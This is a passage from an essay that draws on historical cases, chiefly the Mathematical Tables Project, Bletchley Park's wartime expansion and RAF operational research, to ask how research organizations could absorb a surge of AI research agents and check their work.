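Something like this happened in biomedical research, where laboratories took on many more postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate and a temporary post) but the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s, about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. By the 2000s, no more than 20% to 30% could expect a position in academic research.

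The surge also gave reviewers more work. Researchers sent the NIH about 20,500 applications for its main type of individual grant in 1998 and 29,200 in 2006. The agency awarded slightly fewer of these grants in 2006 than in 1998, although its budget was about twice as large. Applicants responded by revising and resubmitting, and the share of first-time winners who succeeded with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend choosing a sustainable level of research and moving toward it slowly.

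Extra money may not buy a proportionate amount of extra research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and when a government suddenly wants more research than the existing scientists can do, it bids up their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending raised wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defense. He estimated that the usual measures of the effect of such spending could be 30% to 50% too high. A program that seemed to buy 15% more research may have bought only 10% to 12% more. Private firms also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research of their own.

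Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) notes that mining and civil engineers, who had little to do with defense, did not get the same raises, which makes it more likely that government spending was the cause. The supply of workers eventually responds, but Freeman and Salzman point out that students need years to learn technical skills, which can produce cycles of shortage and glut. This delay largely does not apply to AI agents, since a laboratory can run another copy as soon as it has the computing power. Chip prices and the wages of experienced human reviewers could still rise in the same way.

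### When a field has too much to read

Even good additional papers have to compete for readers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, the ranking of its most-cited papers changes less from one year to the next. They measured the correlation between consecutive years' rankings of a field's 50 most-cited papers, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000.

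Chu and Evans offer two explanations. The first is that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, which gives authors a reason to stay close to familiar ideas. The second is that new ideas draw attention away from each other. In a small field, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took about nine years to get there, as one reader after another came across it. In the largest fields, the few papers that joined the top 0.1% usually did so in less than a year, which suggests that papers without immediate attention rarely got there later.

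They also counted disruptive papers, meaning those that later authors tend to cite without citing the older work behind them. The predicted share fell from 49% in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in a field with 100,000. The number of disruptive papers still rose from 490 to about 13,000, or about 27-fold for a hundredfold increase in papers, as if the duplication exponent were 0.7. The number of highly disruptive papers, the top 5% on this measure, rose only from 88 to 600, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4.

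These exponents are only rough comparisons, because they relate disruptive papers to all papers rather than ideas to researchers. Large fields also tend to be older. Chu and Evans still found the pattern after accounting for the passage of time, but they cannot prove that size causes it. If it does, many competent machine-written papers could make an important paper harder to notice, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

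### Do alignment researchers add up?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, doubts that extra people would bring a solution to alignment much closer. He argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled ones would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people who can lead such research are rare, and each new one pursues a different direction based on a different intuition about the problem. Assistants and support staff might make one leader about twice as fast, but a second leader barely helps the first. In his simplest model, every direction takes 30 years to succeed, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join.

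Soares acknowledges that some directions would take less time than others, and the strength of his argument depends on how much they vary. If each takes between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one leader needs 30 years on average, the quickest of four needs 24, and the quickest of nine needs 22, so extra leaders help only a little. If success instead has the same chance of arriving in any year, however long the search has lasted, four leaders working separately need a quarter of the time on average, so their work stacks perfectly. Some directions may also never succeed. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, one leader will probably fail, but ten leaders pursuing different directions have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

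The strongest objection to applying Soares's explanation to AI is that it relies on human intuitions being so scattered. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, so thousands of them could pursue a single direction together, though they might also share blind spots and leave better directions unexplored. Some alignment research also needs no visionary leader. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude could work on ten alignment failures separately because each had its own benchmark. Soares's argument applies best to conceptual research, where nobody can divide up the later steps until someone has worked out the earlier ones.

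## How did a few mathematicians direct hundreds of human computers?

Calculating a large mathematical table is nearly the opposite of the conceptual research that Soares has in mind, because once a few experts have worked out a method, they can divide almost all the remaining work among people who do not understand it. Before electronic computers, scientists, engineers and navigators looked up logarithms, sines and other functions in printed tables. A single table could take one person years to calculate, and people employed to do these calculations were called "computers".

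### De Prony's three tiers

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organized the calculation of new logarithmic and trigonometric tables for a national land survey. Inspired by Adam Smith's account of the division of labor, he split the staff into three tiers. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas and the number of decimal places. Seven or eight planners used the formulas to calculate starting values and wrote instructions for the computers. The computers, sixty to ninety people working mostly at home, then filled in the pages. Many were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution.

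The computers only had to add and subtract, because the planners used the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each of those differences is 2 more than the one before. Someone who doesn't know how to square a number can therefore add 2 to 9, then add the resulting 11 to 25, to get the next square, 36. Taking differences of logarithms repeatedly never gives an exact constant, but it comes close enough over a short stretch of the table, after which the planners supplied a new starting value.

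The planners also had to check the results. Recalculating every entry would have taken as much work as the computers had saved them, so they looked for irregularities in the differences between neighboring entries.

The work went well at nearly every step, and de Prony's staff filled 19 manuscript volumes, but hardly anyone used them. The trigonometric tables assumed a decimal division of the circle, which the government left out of its metric law of 1795. Funding ran out, the publisher went bankrupt, and the first excerpt appeared in print about a century later.

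### A computing office for the unemployed

The Mathematical Tables Project used a similar division of labor on a larger scale. It began in New York in January 1938 under the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which created jobs for the unemployed during the Great Depression. The National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory, sponsored it. The project's director, Arnold Lowan, taught an evening course on relativity. One of his students, Gertrude Blanch, was working as a bookkeeper and handed in unusually good papers. According to MacTutor's *Gertrude Blanch*, she told him on the bus home that she had a doctorate in mathematics.

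Lowan hired her, and she led the project's planning committee. She had spent 14 years in clerical jobs, rising to office manager. In *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, Rankin thinks she probably learned to organize workers efficiently in those jobs.

At its largest, the project had about 450 computers and, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, 12 mathematicians. That is about 38 computers for each mathematician, compared with roughly six in de Prony's organization. Most of the computers knew only basic arithmetic. Blanch's committee grouped them by operation, according to *Prehistory*, a short history from the Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two divided.

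Many of the computers did not understand negative numbers, so Blanch arranged the work to not require it. They wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red, and followed rules posted on the wall. Black plus black made black, and red plus red made red. If a sum had one number of each color, they handed the sheet to another group, which subtracted.

The planners broke each calculation into small steps on a worksheet, which also let the workers check one another's results. A separate group then looked for errors, and supervisors reviewed the sheets. The project's leaders reserved its few adding machines, all secondhand, for calculating starting values and verifying results.

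Even though the tasks were so simple, the staff took up much of their managers' time. Ida Rhodes, a mathematician and nurse who worked with Blanch, spent most of her days looking after workers who had tuberculosis, polio, epilepsy or physical disabilities. She and Blanch began their own work in the evening, after everyone else had gone home.

### The table of natural logarithms

The project's largest table, published in four volumes in 1941, gives natural logarithms to 16 decimal places. The natural logarithm of n is the power to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give n. Two volumes cover the whole numbers up to 100,000, and the other two cover decimal numbers from 0.0001 to 10.

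*A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) explains how the project calculated its logarithms. The planners started from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had spent six years calculating in the eighteenth century. It gave the logarithms of the first 2,200 whole numbers, and of primes up to 10,009, to 48 places. Other composite numbers needed only addition, because ln(A × B) = ln A + ln B. For example, 10,036 is 2 × 2 × 13 × 193, so ln 10,036 = ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 13 + ln 193.

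That left the 8,361 primes between 10,009 and 100,000, which have no smaller factors to add up. The project calculated their logarithms from those of their neighbors. If n is one of these primes, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so each is twice a smaller number and its logarithm is easy to get. Multiplying the neighbors together gives n² − 1, which is almost n², so the average of their logarithms is almost ln n. The exact relation is:

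ln n = [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)]/2 + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/[3(2n² − 1)³] + …

For 10,037, the first prime after 10,009, the calculation to 12 places is:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| ln 10,036 | 9.213933907486 |
| ln 10,038 | 9.214133170215 |
| Average of the two | 9.214033538851 |
| Correction, 1/(2 × 10,037² − 1) | 0.000000004963 |
| ln 10,037 | 9.214033543814 |

The next term in the formula is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, too small to matter, so the planners dropped it and all later terms. A mathematician had to find a suitable formula and show that one correction was enough. After that, the same few steps worked for every remaining prime.

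The computers worked to 20 places, although the printed table has only 16, because rounding errors add up. For example, 2.4 + 2.4 is 4.8, which rounds to 5, but rounding both numbers first gives 2 + 2 = 4. The logarithm of a composite number could be the sum of several rounded values, and the decimal volumes required a further subtraction. With four spare digits, an error of one unit in the 20th place changes the printed 16th digit in only about one in 10,000 cases.

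### Finding the mistakes

The project found errors by taking the differences between successive entries, as de Prony's planners had. Suppose a computer writes 17 instead of 16 in a list of the first seven squares. The differences become 3, 5, 8, 8, 11 and 13, and the differences between those become 2, 3, 0, 3 and 2, when they should all be 2. The error of 1 has changed three of these second differences by +1, −2 and +1, centered on the wrong entry. Taking differences again gives +1, −3, +3 and −1 where there should be only zeros, which makes the error easier to spot. A checker can therefore see where the error is and how large it is without knowing anything about squares.

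Logarithms work in much the same way, because repeated differences between them soon become almost zero. The staff applied the test to the 20-place values and again after rounding them to 16 places. However, rounding leaves small irregularities that can hide a one-unit error, and Roegel expects occasional errors of that size in the 20th place. Differencing would also miss a mistake that changed many entries smoothly, such as adding the same wrong amount to all of them.

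Another check compared the decimal volumes with the whole-number volumes. Every number in the decimal volumes is a whole number divided by 10,000, so its logarithm is smaller than the whole number's by ln 10,000, or 4 ln 10. For instance, ln 0.2805 = ln 2,805 − 4 ln 10. The staff added up ten entries from the whole-number volumes and the ten matching entries from the decimal volumes. The two totals had to differ by 40 ln 10, about 92.1034, apart from any rounding. One comparison thus tested ten subtractions, but it could not catch an error in an original logarithm, because the error would appear in both totals and cancel out.

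To catch errors of that kind, the project needed a table that somebody else had calculated. The British table maker Alexander John Thompson had published base-10 logarithms for the whole numbers from 10,000 to 100,000, except those between 20,000 and 30,000. The staff added Thompson's values in groups of ten, multiplied the sums by ln 10 to convert them to natural logarithms, and found no errors in either his table or their own. They also found 13 wrong entries in Wolfram's table, most of them probably misprints.

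### Winning over the scientists

Scientists did not immediately respect the project, even though its tables were good. Most disliked the idea of a computing project for the unemployed, and critics of the WPA mocked its workers as idlers living on public money. Rankin quotes the historian David Alan Grier, who summarized one critic as arguing that scientists are successful people and the poor are not, so the poor cannot be scientists and should not do computation.

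The project's low status may have helped it recruit good planners. Lowan and Blanch were both Jewish, and universities were reluctant to hire Jews or women. In Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), Grier describes the project's leaders as people with advanced degrees who had no chance of a mathematical job during the Depression. A laboratory that had to compete for such people would have had much more trouble hiring them.

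The National Security Agency's *The Mathematical Tables Project* concludes that users found few errors, if any, in the published tables. Yet NIST links the growing respect for the project to Cornelius Lanczos, a Hungarian mathematician and physicist who had worked with Albert Einstein, joining its planning committee. Rhodes also remembered Einstein praising the work to Lowan. Nobody measured scientists' opinions, so it is hard to separate Lanczos's influence from the effects of the project's record or the growing wartime need for calculations.

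The WPA stopped running the project in March 1943, and the National Bureau of Standards took over (National Bureau of Standards, 1945). The government's wartime research agency provided the money, and one of the agency's panels chose the work. A smaller staff produced ballistics tables for the Army and tables for LORAN, a radio navigation system. They also worked on the best bombing patterns for clearing minefields, and did calculations for the Manhattan Project without knowing what they were for. Blanch recalled that some material already in the project's files went to Los Alamos by plane.

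Histories differ on how many volumes the project published, with NIST counting 37 and the NSA 28. NIST's count apparently comes from the National Bureau of Standards' numbering of its series, which runs from MT1 to MT37. The last 20 items are reprints of journal articles, none longer than 28 pages, according to the catalogue in the Bureau's *Mathematical Tables* (1947). MT15 was not the project's work, according to the 1945 catalogue. Excluding these 21 items leaves 16 volumes. Roegel lists those 16 and another 12 from outside the series, most of them published by Columbia University Press, for a total of 28.

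The National Bureau of Standards' *Activities in Applied Mathematics 1946-1947* (1947) reports that by June 1947 the project had 60 staff and used punched-card machines for some of the calculation and differencing. The next year Blanch presented a paper on differencing with an accounting machine at an IBM forum. Part of the staff moved to Washington in 1948, and Blanch moved to Los Angeles to run another computing office. Electronic computers gradually replaced human ones.

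The project's most widely used legacy is a 1,046-page volume of formulas and tables, which two of its veterans, Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, edited and the Bureau published in 1964. NIST's *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a history of the book, credits the volume's success partly to collecting the most important information in one place. Scientists had cited the volume more than 23,000 times by about 2000.

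### The work Blanch could not split up

The project shows that a few mathematicians can direct hundreds of untrained people, but it is poor evidence about how quickly such a group can work. Roegel describes the project's purpose as keeping the computers busy while doing something useful. Desk calculators were fairly common by the late 1930s, but the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible, so people did most of the calculation with pencils. An office in a hurry would probably have bought more machines and hired fewer people. The ratio of 38 computers per mathematician is therefore weak evidence about how many AI agents one researcher could usefully direct.

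The work was also unusually easy to check. Every entry had one right answer, and differencing could expose many errors without anyone knowing that answer. AI agents can get a similar check from machine-checked proofs, but not in most research. Differencing also relied on the human computers making scattered mistakes, so it could miss errors caused by weaknesses that every copy of an AI model shares.

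Blanch could not divide the planning into steps that untrained people could follow. Somebody had to decide which functions scientists needed, how closely to space the entries and which formula to use, and then work out how much error the formula would introduce. The project discussed the choice of tables with leading mathematicians, physicists and engineers.

For harder functions, planning could be a large part of the work. Mathieu functions, which appear in problems about waves and vibrations, depend on special values that are difficult to calculate accurately. In 1946 Blanch published a method that corrected these values and the related coefficients together. She had found only methods that required cumbersome repeated calculation in the literature. The following year, her colleagues worked on an integral of a function with many sharp peaks. For one parameter value, they could calculate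 it numerically with a lot of labor. For a much smaller value, they first had to derive formulas for the function's behavior near each peak, and hiring more people to do arithmetic would not have produced those formulas any sooner.

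## How did Bletchley Park absorb thousands of staff?

Codebreaking at Bletchley Park, like table making, combined a little expert work with a great deal of simpler work. But a decoded message soon lost its value, and the Germans could make a successful method useless by changing a procedure. The Government Code and Cypher School, the agency at Bletchley Park, also had to grow while it worked, from about 200 staff at the outbreak of war to nearly 9,000 in early 1945. The figures below come from Grey and Sturdy (2006), in *Historicising knowledge-intensive organizations*, Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, and Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*.

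| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | about 200 |
| December 1940 | 674 |
| March 1942 | 1,576 |
| December 1942 | 3,116 |
| December 1943 | 6,864 |
| End of 1944 | 8,743 |
| January 1945 | 8,955 |
| End of the war | 5,781 |

Several organizations had staff at Bletchley, and historians who include more of these organizations count 10,000 people or more. The figure for March 1942 is low because the agency was moving its diplomatic and commercial sections to London. Grey and Sturdy think the agency may have had 2,500 staff before the move.

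Until the end of 1943, the staff doubled about every ten months, faster than the yearly doubling in the earlier illustration of Penrose's argument about training managers. Bletchley could absorb them partly because most recruits did not need to become experts. Of the 10,000 or so staff, perhaps 1,000 worked on codebreaking, translation, research or the assessment of intelligence. About three quarters of the staff were women, most of them in clerical and machine work.

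The agency had more trouble finding mechanics, skilled radio operators and clerical supervisors than codebreakers. Before the war, it had used its university contacts to pick out about 60 suitable recruits and had given some of them a course. In a postwar review, Nigel de Grey, the agency's deputy head, judged that the supply of codebreakers had been adequate.

### A plan made before the messages came

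The German armed forces enciphered many of their radio messages on Enigma machines, which replaced each letter with another by passing an electrical signal through rotating wheels and a plugboard. Everyone on a network set their machines to the same key, which changed daily. Anyone who found the key could read all of that day's messages on the network.

In July 1939 Polish codebreakers, who had read Enigma messages for years, gave the British a replica of the machine and explained their methods. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician who arrived at Bletchley Park in September, realized that breaking Enigma would produce far more material than a few scholars could handle. The British were already intercepting hundreds of messages a day. Welchman (1986) recalls in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* that he drew up a plan to join radio interception, analysis of the intercepted messages,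 key finding, decoding and intelligence. Edward Travis, then the agency's second-in-command, won approval for it, and recruitment began before the codebreakers had found any current key.

Sale's *Gordon Welchman* describes how the plan paired codebreakers with the people who would use their results. Hut 6 worked on army and air force messages and passed them to Hut 3 for intelligence. Hut 8 and Hut 4 did the same for naval messages. The sections were named after the wooden huts where they started, and kept those names when they moved.

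In May 1940 the Germans changed a procedure, and the main Polish method stopped working. By then Hut 6 had a trained team, which kept finding keys by exploiting German operators' careless mistakes until British machines took over some of the work. That autumn, decoded messages suggested that German forces would soon be operating in the Balkans and Africa, so Welchman asked for another expansion. Much of the new capacity was ready when the Germans became active there in spring 1941.

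Welchman was describing his own achievement, but the sequence is instructive. He could prepare the later steps because he knew roughly what they would handle: German military messages, many with predictable wording. A laboratory expecting a surge of AI research may have a much vaguer idea of what it will need to check and use.

### One message, from radio to commander

By 1944, radio operators at intercept stations wrote down the enciphered letters of army and air force messages. About 10,000 people worked in the interception service, mostly outside Bletchley. Hut 6's control room coordinated the stations' listening by telephone, and the stations sent the messages to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle.

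The 6812th Signal Security Detachment, an American unit that worked with Hut 6, described the next steps in its report *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*. Staff in the Registration Room sorted 3,000 to 4,000 messages a day by key. A team of codebreakers called a watch then looked for a crib, a guess at some of the German text behind a message. Machine Room staff arranged for a Bombe to test the guess.

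A Bombe was an electromechanical machine whose rotating drums imitated the wheels of many Enigmas. It ran through the possible wheel positions and stopped at any that might fit the crib. The operators who set it up and ran it were mostly members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens. Somebody then had to test each stop in case it was a false alarm. Once the codebreakers had the key, operators in the Decoding Room typed the enciphered messages into adapted British cipher machines to produce the German text.

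The watch saw the decoded messages before they went to Hut 3, because they supplied the cribs used to find later keys. A delay in decoding could therefore make those keys harder to find, as well as holding up the messages already waiting.

The 6813th Signal Security Detachment's *American 6813 Division History October 1945* (1945), reproduced on the website Codes and Ciphers, describes Hut 3's work. Staff sorted messages by urgency, repaired garbled German and translated it. They added explanations with help from specialists, and then army, navy or air force advisers drafted signals to ministries and commanders. A message rarely meant much by itself, so clerks also indexed names, units and other details. By the end of the war, Bletchley's indexes held several million items.

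### Machines that needed thousands of people

The Bombes replaced a great deal of hand testing but created work for many more people. Each machine needed about ten staff to keep it running around the clock. The agency had only six machines in August 1941, according to Smith, or eight to twelve by Welchman's recollection. By the end of the war it had about 200 in Britain. The number of Wrens rose from 159 in March 1942 to 2,546 in the winter of 1944.

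The machines were expensive too. In December 1940 the manufacturer, the British Tabulating Machine Company, quoted £7,500 each for another twelve. Smith points out that the same money would have paid 225 junior codebreakers for a year.

The same company ran a punched-card section at Bletchley, with about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians. Clerks recorded information from past messages as holes in cards, and some machines could process 300 cards a minute. Codebreakers used this catalogue to find wording that might recur, which gave them cribs. They also depended on the section to find naval keys.

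The improvement came partly from adding machines and partly from staff learning to use them, as monthly statistics in *The History of Hut 6*, the section's internal account, show. Between September 1943 and December 1944, the average number of standard Bombes in action rose from 62 to 128, while the number of jobs they completed each month rose from 7,136 to 20,887. Each machine was therefore completing about 40% more jobs a month, even though the average job still took about ten runs.

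In May 1943 a machine that had finished a job waited about half an hour on average before anyone cleared it for the next one. By the end of 1944 the wait was about eight minutes. The history attributes much of the improvement to better communication between sections and to daily records that drew attention to delays. An AI laboratory could find where to add people or tools by keeping similar records of how long finished work waits for a reviewer.

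### The letter to Churchill

On October 21, 1941, four senior codebreakers wrote directly to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, because months of requests through the normal channels had failed. They were Welchman, Alan Turing (the mathematician who designed the first British Bombe), Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry. Their letter, available in the University of Virginia's *Letter to Winston Churchill*, describes three shortages:

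- **Punched cards.** The section had stopped working night shifts because it was short of staff and those it had were overworked. This delayed the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day. To restart the night shifts, it immediately needed about twenty more untrained clerks.
- **Decoding.** Since May, Hut 6 had been unable to decode all the army and air force messages intercepted in the Middle East. It needed about twenty trained typists.
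- **Testing.** In July the authorities had promised Wrens to test the Bombes' output, but none had come. Skilled staff from Huts 6 and 8 were doing the testing themselves.

About forty people would have relieved the first two shortages, in an agency that probably had well over a thousand. The shortage of typists was the clearest bottleneck, because radio operators had already intercepted the messages and more codebreakers would not have sped up the typing. The testing problem was less obvious because, according to the letter, it had not delayed any results, but it kept skilled staff from other work. Something similar could happen in an AI laboratory if its best researchers have to check routine output because nobody has arranged another way to do it.

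The four were asking for resources, so they had a reason to make the problems sound urgent. But they named specific sections, numbers and delays that Churchill's staff could check. Their letter is better evidence about 1941 than Welchman's later memory that Hut 6 was running smoothly by that August. In the letter, they praised Travis for keeping them well supplied with Bombes, which seems generous given how few there were. They may have wanted to protect him, since they insisted they were not criticizing him.

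The codebreakers at Bletchley Park thought they had trouble getting staff partly because their requests were so small. Officials allocating labor across a country at war had little reason to notice a request for twenty typists.

Churchill marked the letter "Action this day" and ordered that they get everything they wanted "on extreme priority". The agency split in February 1942. Alastair Denniston, its head since 1919, went to London to run the diplomatic and commercial work, and Travis took charge of Bletchley and military codebreaking. Smith notes that Keith Jeffery, the official historian of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, linked Denniston's fall directly to the letter. Quarrels over access to the Bombes also contributed. Travis replaced several section heads, including Turing, who was a poor manager. A committee began allocating time on the Bombes.

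Recruitment seems to have sped up, but by less than it appears from the totals. The staff grew by about 60 people a month between December 1940 and March 1942, and by about 170 a month during the rest of 1942. The first figure is too low because staff left for London when the agency split. If the agency had 2,500 people before the split, it had been growing by more than 120 a month. The letter probably helped, but the growing volume of messages and the arrival of more Bombes would have required more staff anyway.

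### Factory, college or muddle?

Historians disagree about what kind of organization took in these people. According to Smith, Jon Agar's *The Government Machine* argues that Bletchley changed from something like a college into an industrialized bureaucracy, with a detailed division of labor and machines at the bottlenecks. Agar credits technical specialists with driving such changes across the British government.

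Grey, in *Decoding Organization*, also describes a shift toward factory-like work between 1940 and 1942, but says Bletchley remained a mixture of factory-like and less regimented work. In the office that operated Typex, the British cipher machine, managers recorded the output of each shift, machine and worker. In Hut 3, by contrast, an internal review found that people who did their work well could do it in their own way. In Hut 6, a major might work under a lieutenant or a younger civilian who was better at the job.

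Smith objects to Agar's explanation of why the agency mechanized. The agency had employed a few mathematicians since at least the early 1930s without mechanizing its codebreaking. When Turing proposed the Bombe, two of its most important supporters were Travis, who had come from the navy, and Frank Birch, a historian. In Smith's account, senior staff were often indifferent or hostile to machines and accepted them only when a crisis left little choice. Even then they planned poorly. The agency had no formal system for sharing Bombe time until 1942, about two years after the first machine arrived.

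The response to a new naval Enigma supports Smith. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel, which multiplied the number of possible settings by 26. Two groups of British engineers developed rival faster Bombes and quarreled so badly that de Grey eventually allowed one group to continue its tests only if it did not touch the other's machines. That December, codebreakers found a way to break the new cipher using the old Bombes. By the end of 1943, 75 of the 95 four-wheel Bombes available came from the United States, which was mobilizing far more money and industry for wartime research. The British engineers' disagreements delayed mechanization, so having technical specialists did not guarantee that it would happen quickly.

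Grey's description of Bletchley as a mixture seems the best account of how it worked. Smith largely agrees in a later article that codebreakers and translators kept their freedom while machine sections ran like factories. Smith's claim that Bletchley changed in response to crises fits the Bombes better than Hut 6, where Welchman and Travis built the organization before the messages arrived. Smith could reply that the war itself was the crisis, but then almost any change at Bletchley would count as a response to a crisis.

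The mixture also suggests that an institution can go through a surge without managing all its staff the same way. Counting output suited typing, where managers knew what a good result looked like, but it would have been a poor way to judge a codebreaker who spent a month on a difficult key.

### What secrecy cost

Most people at Bletchley knew only their own section's work. Many had never heard of Enigma, and some who shared a home never told each other what they did. Dividing knowledge this way limited what any one person could reveal. It may also have made training quicker, since a newcomer had to learn only one step of the work.

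But people found it hard to care about work that nobody would explain. Radio operators at the Sandridge intercept station complained in letters to their union branch's journal that listening to a silent frequency for hours was boring, and that they would do better if they knew more about the messages. One asked to see a few after decoding. Grey and Sturdy cite these letters alongside the station's record for January 1944, when it intercepted 35% of its assigned traffic, compared with 49% to 64% at four other stations. Some radio links were much harder to hear than others, so poor morale may not explain the gap.

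The American Bombe unit instead required every man to understand thoroughly its account of the work, including what happened before and after the Bombes (6812th Signal Security Detachment, 1945). By the end of the war in Europe, the unit was completing about 38% more runs a day than British units doing the same job, although the British had much more experience. This is the unit's own comparison, and its men may have differed from the British operators in other ways, but it suggests that explaining the whole process did not prevent fast work.

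Secrecy probably also made it harder to get staff, because officials could not know what they were being asked to support. But without secrecy, the work might have stopped altogether. Welchman warned in 1944 that Bletchley's machines were only just adequate and that small German improvements could defeat them. The Germans would almost certainly have made such improvements if they had learned how much the British were reading.

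The agency therefore hid where its intelligence came from, even from most of the people who used it. By April 1940 as few as 30 officers outside the agency and MI6 knew the source. Others received decoded messages rewritten as reports from spies, including an invented agent called Boniface. Later, special liaison units at commanders' headquarters guided the use of the intelligence, much as civilian scientists elsewhere advised commands in person.

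## How did wartime scientists get their findings used?

Civilian scientists who advised military commands in person did operational research, the study of operations in progress to find ways to improve them. They usually worked in a commander's headquarters, on questions such as how high a patrol aircraft should fly. Their groups were tiny compared with Bletchley Park. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), gives a total of 200 scientific officers in RAF commands in March 1945. The scientists' main difficulty came at the last step of the chain from problem to use, when somebody had to change an order because of their findings.

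### From radar to the operations room

The practice grew out of radar work in 1938, when scientists at Bawdsey, the RAF's radar research station, studied how staff turned radar readings into information that could guide fighters. The next year, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, saw how useful the team was during an air exercise and asked for a permanent section at headquarters. Only two or three RAF officers knew much about radar, and technical officers tended to care more about the equipment than about the implications of using it.

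The physicist Patrick Blackett organized a similar group for anti-aircraft guns. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, whose aircraft protected shipping from German submarines, or U-boats. The section there never had more than about 25 members. HistoryNet quotes a recruit who counted more biologists and physiologists than physicists and mathematicians, including an expert on oyster reproduction.

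Blackett described the method later that year in a short paper, "Scientists at the Operational Level". Scientists would take the records of, say, six months of air attacks on U-boats, account for the results numerically, and then look for better tactics. The establishments that designed weapons could not do this because secrecy kept the signals, track charts and combat reports from them. The scientists therefore had to work in or near the operations room. Blackett thought even collecting the records was valuable, since staffs often did not know what their operations were achieving.

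In one of Blackett's examples, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50% more efficient than weapon B, but B has four successes in action and A has two. If crews used both equally often and the calculation was right, A would still get two or fewer of the six successes about 18% of the time. An officer who gave up weapon A on this evidence could easily be making a mistake.

### The depth-charge settings

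Coastal Command's crews mostly attacked U-boats with depth charges, which explode underwater without having to touch the target. E. J. Williams, a physicist in the section, analyzed the attacks up to August 1941. Only about 1% had definitely sunk a U-boat, and another 2.5% probably had.

Aircrews usually set their depth charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet. The naval analyst Brian McCue explains why in his review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*. U-boat crews often saw the aircraft coming and dived, and on average a boat had been out of sight for 50 seconds when the aircraft arrived overhead. The setting matched the depth a boat could reach in that time. But the boat could also have turned in any direction, so the airmen had little idea where to drop the charges, and the setting suited the boats they were least likely to hit.

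Williams found that in about 40% of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. If that ratio applies to each attack, these attacks offered about 87% of the possible kills. Yet the charges could hardly harm such boats. The standard 250-pound charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so one exploding at 100 feet would spare any boat above 80 feet. If it exploded at 25 feet, the lethal zone would reach to within 5 or 10 feet of the surface.

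The change took time. According to the Air Ministry's history, the air staff already knew that surfaced boats mattered most, but no firing mechanism could set off a charge at 25 feet until July 1942. The scientists also wanted a more powerful explosive, because a 20% larger lethal radius would increase the lethal volume by nearly three quarters. The Admiralty, which allocated explosives, gave torpedoes priority, and the stronger depth charges did not arrive until April 1942.

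McCue credits Williams's recommendations with a major increase in successful attacks, but the official history describes the results at the end of 1942 as disappointing despite the better depth settings. The air staff then wanted a bigger bomb, while the scientists preferred a larger number of small ones. Photographs taken during attacks showed that poor aim was the more urgent problem. Airmen thought they were accurate to within about 20 yards along the line of flight, but their errors were closer to 50 or 60 yards. Their instructions had stressed aiming ahead of a moving U-boat, and they were aiming too far ahead.

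The section recommended dropping the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, so that a badly aimed line was more likely to put one close to the boat. It calculated that this would raise kills from 19% of attacks to 26%, and the command accepted the change in March 1943. By 1944 about 40% of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, up from 2% or 3% in 1941. We cannot tell how much of that improvement came from the depth setting, because the explosive, the spacing and the crews' aim changed over the same years.

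### Busy mechanics and larger convoys

Coastal Command also wanted more flying from the aircraft it had. A squadron with every aircraft ready to fly is underusing its mechanics, who have nothing to repair. In a trial with one squadron, the scientists added flights until one aircraft was always waiting for mechanics, which showed that the maintenance staff were fully occupied. An observer recorded the state of each aircraft every half-hour.

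In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61% more per aircraft than its previous best, although the maintenance organization had barely changed. The trial covered only one closely watched squadron, so others may have gained less. Nobody else had run the system, so the scientists helped design the procedures for introducing it across the command.

Blackett moved to the Admiralty in January 1942 and studied how well ships and aircraft protected convoys. In the records, the number of ships lost per convoy hardly depended on the convoy's size. If an attack sinks six ships, for example, a convoy of 30 loses a fifth of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses a tenth. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) explains the geometry. A convoy with four times as many ships covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter, so four times as many escorts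 can guard it twice as densely.

Blackett recommended larger convoys, which went against the navy's doctrine. Before doing so, he asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. McCue says that losses then fell dramatically, but escorts, radar and air cover were improving too.

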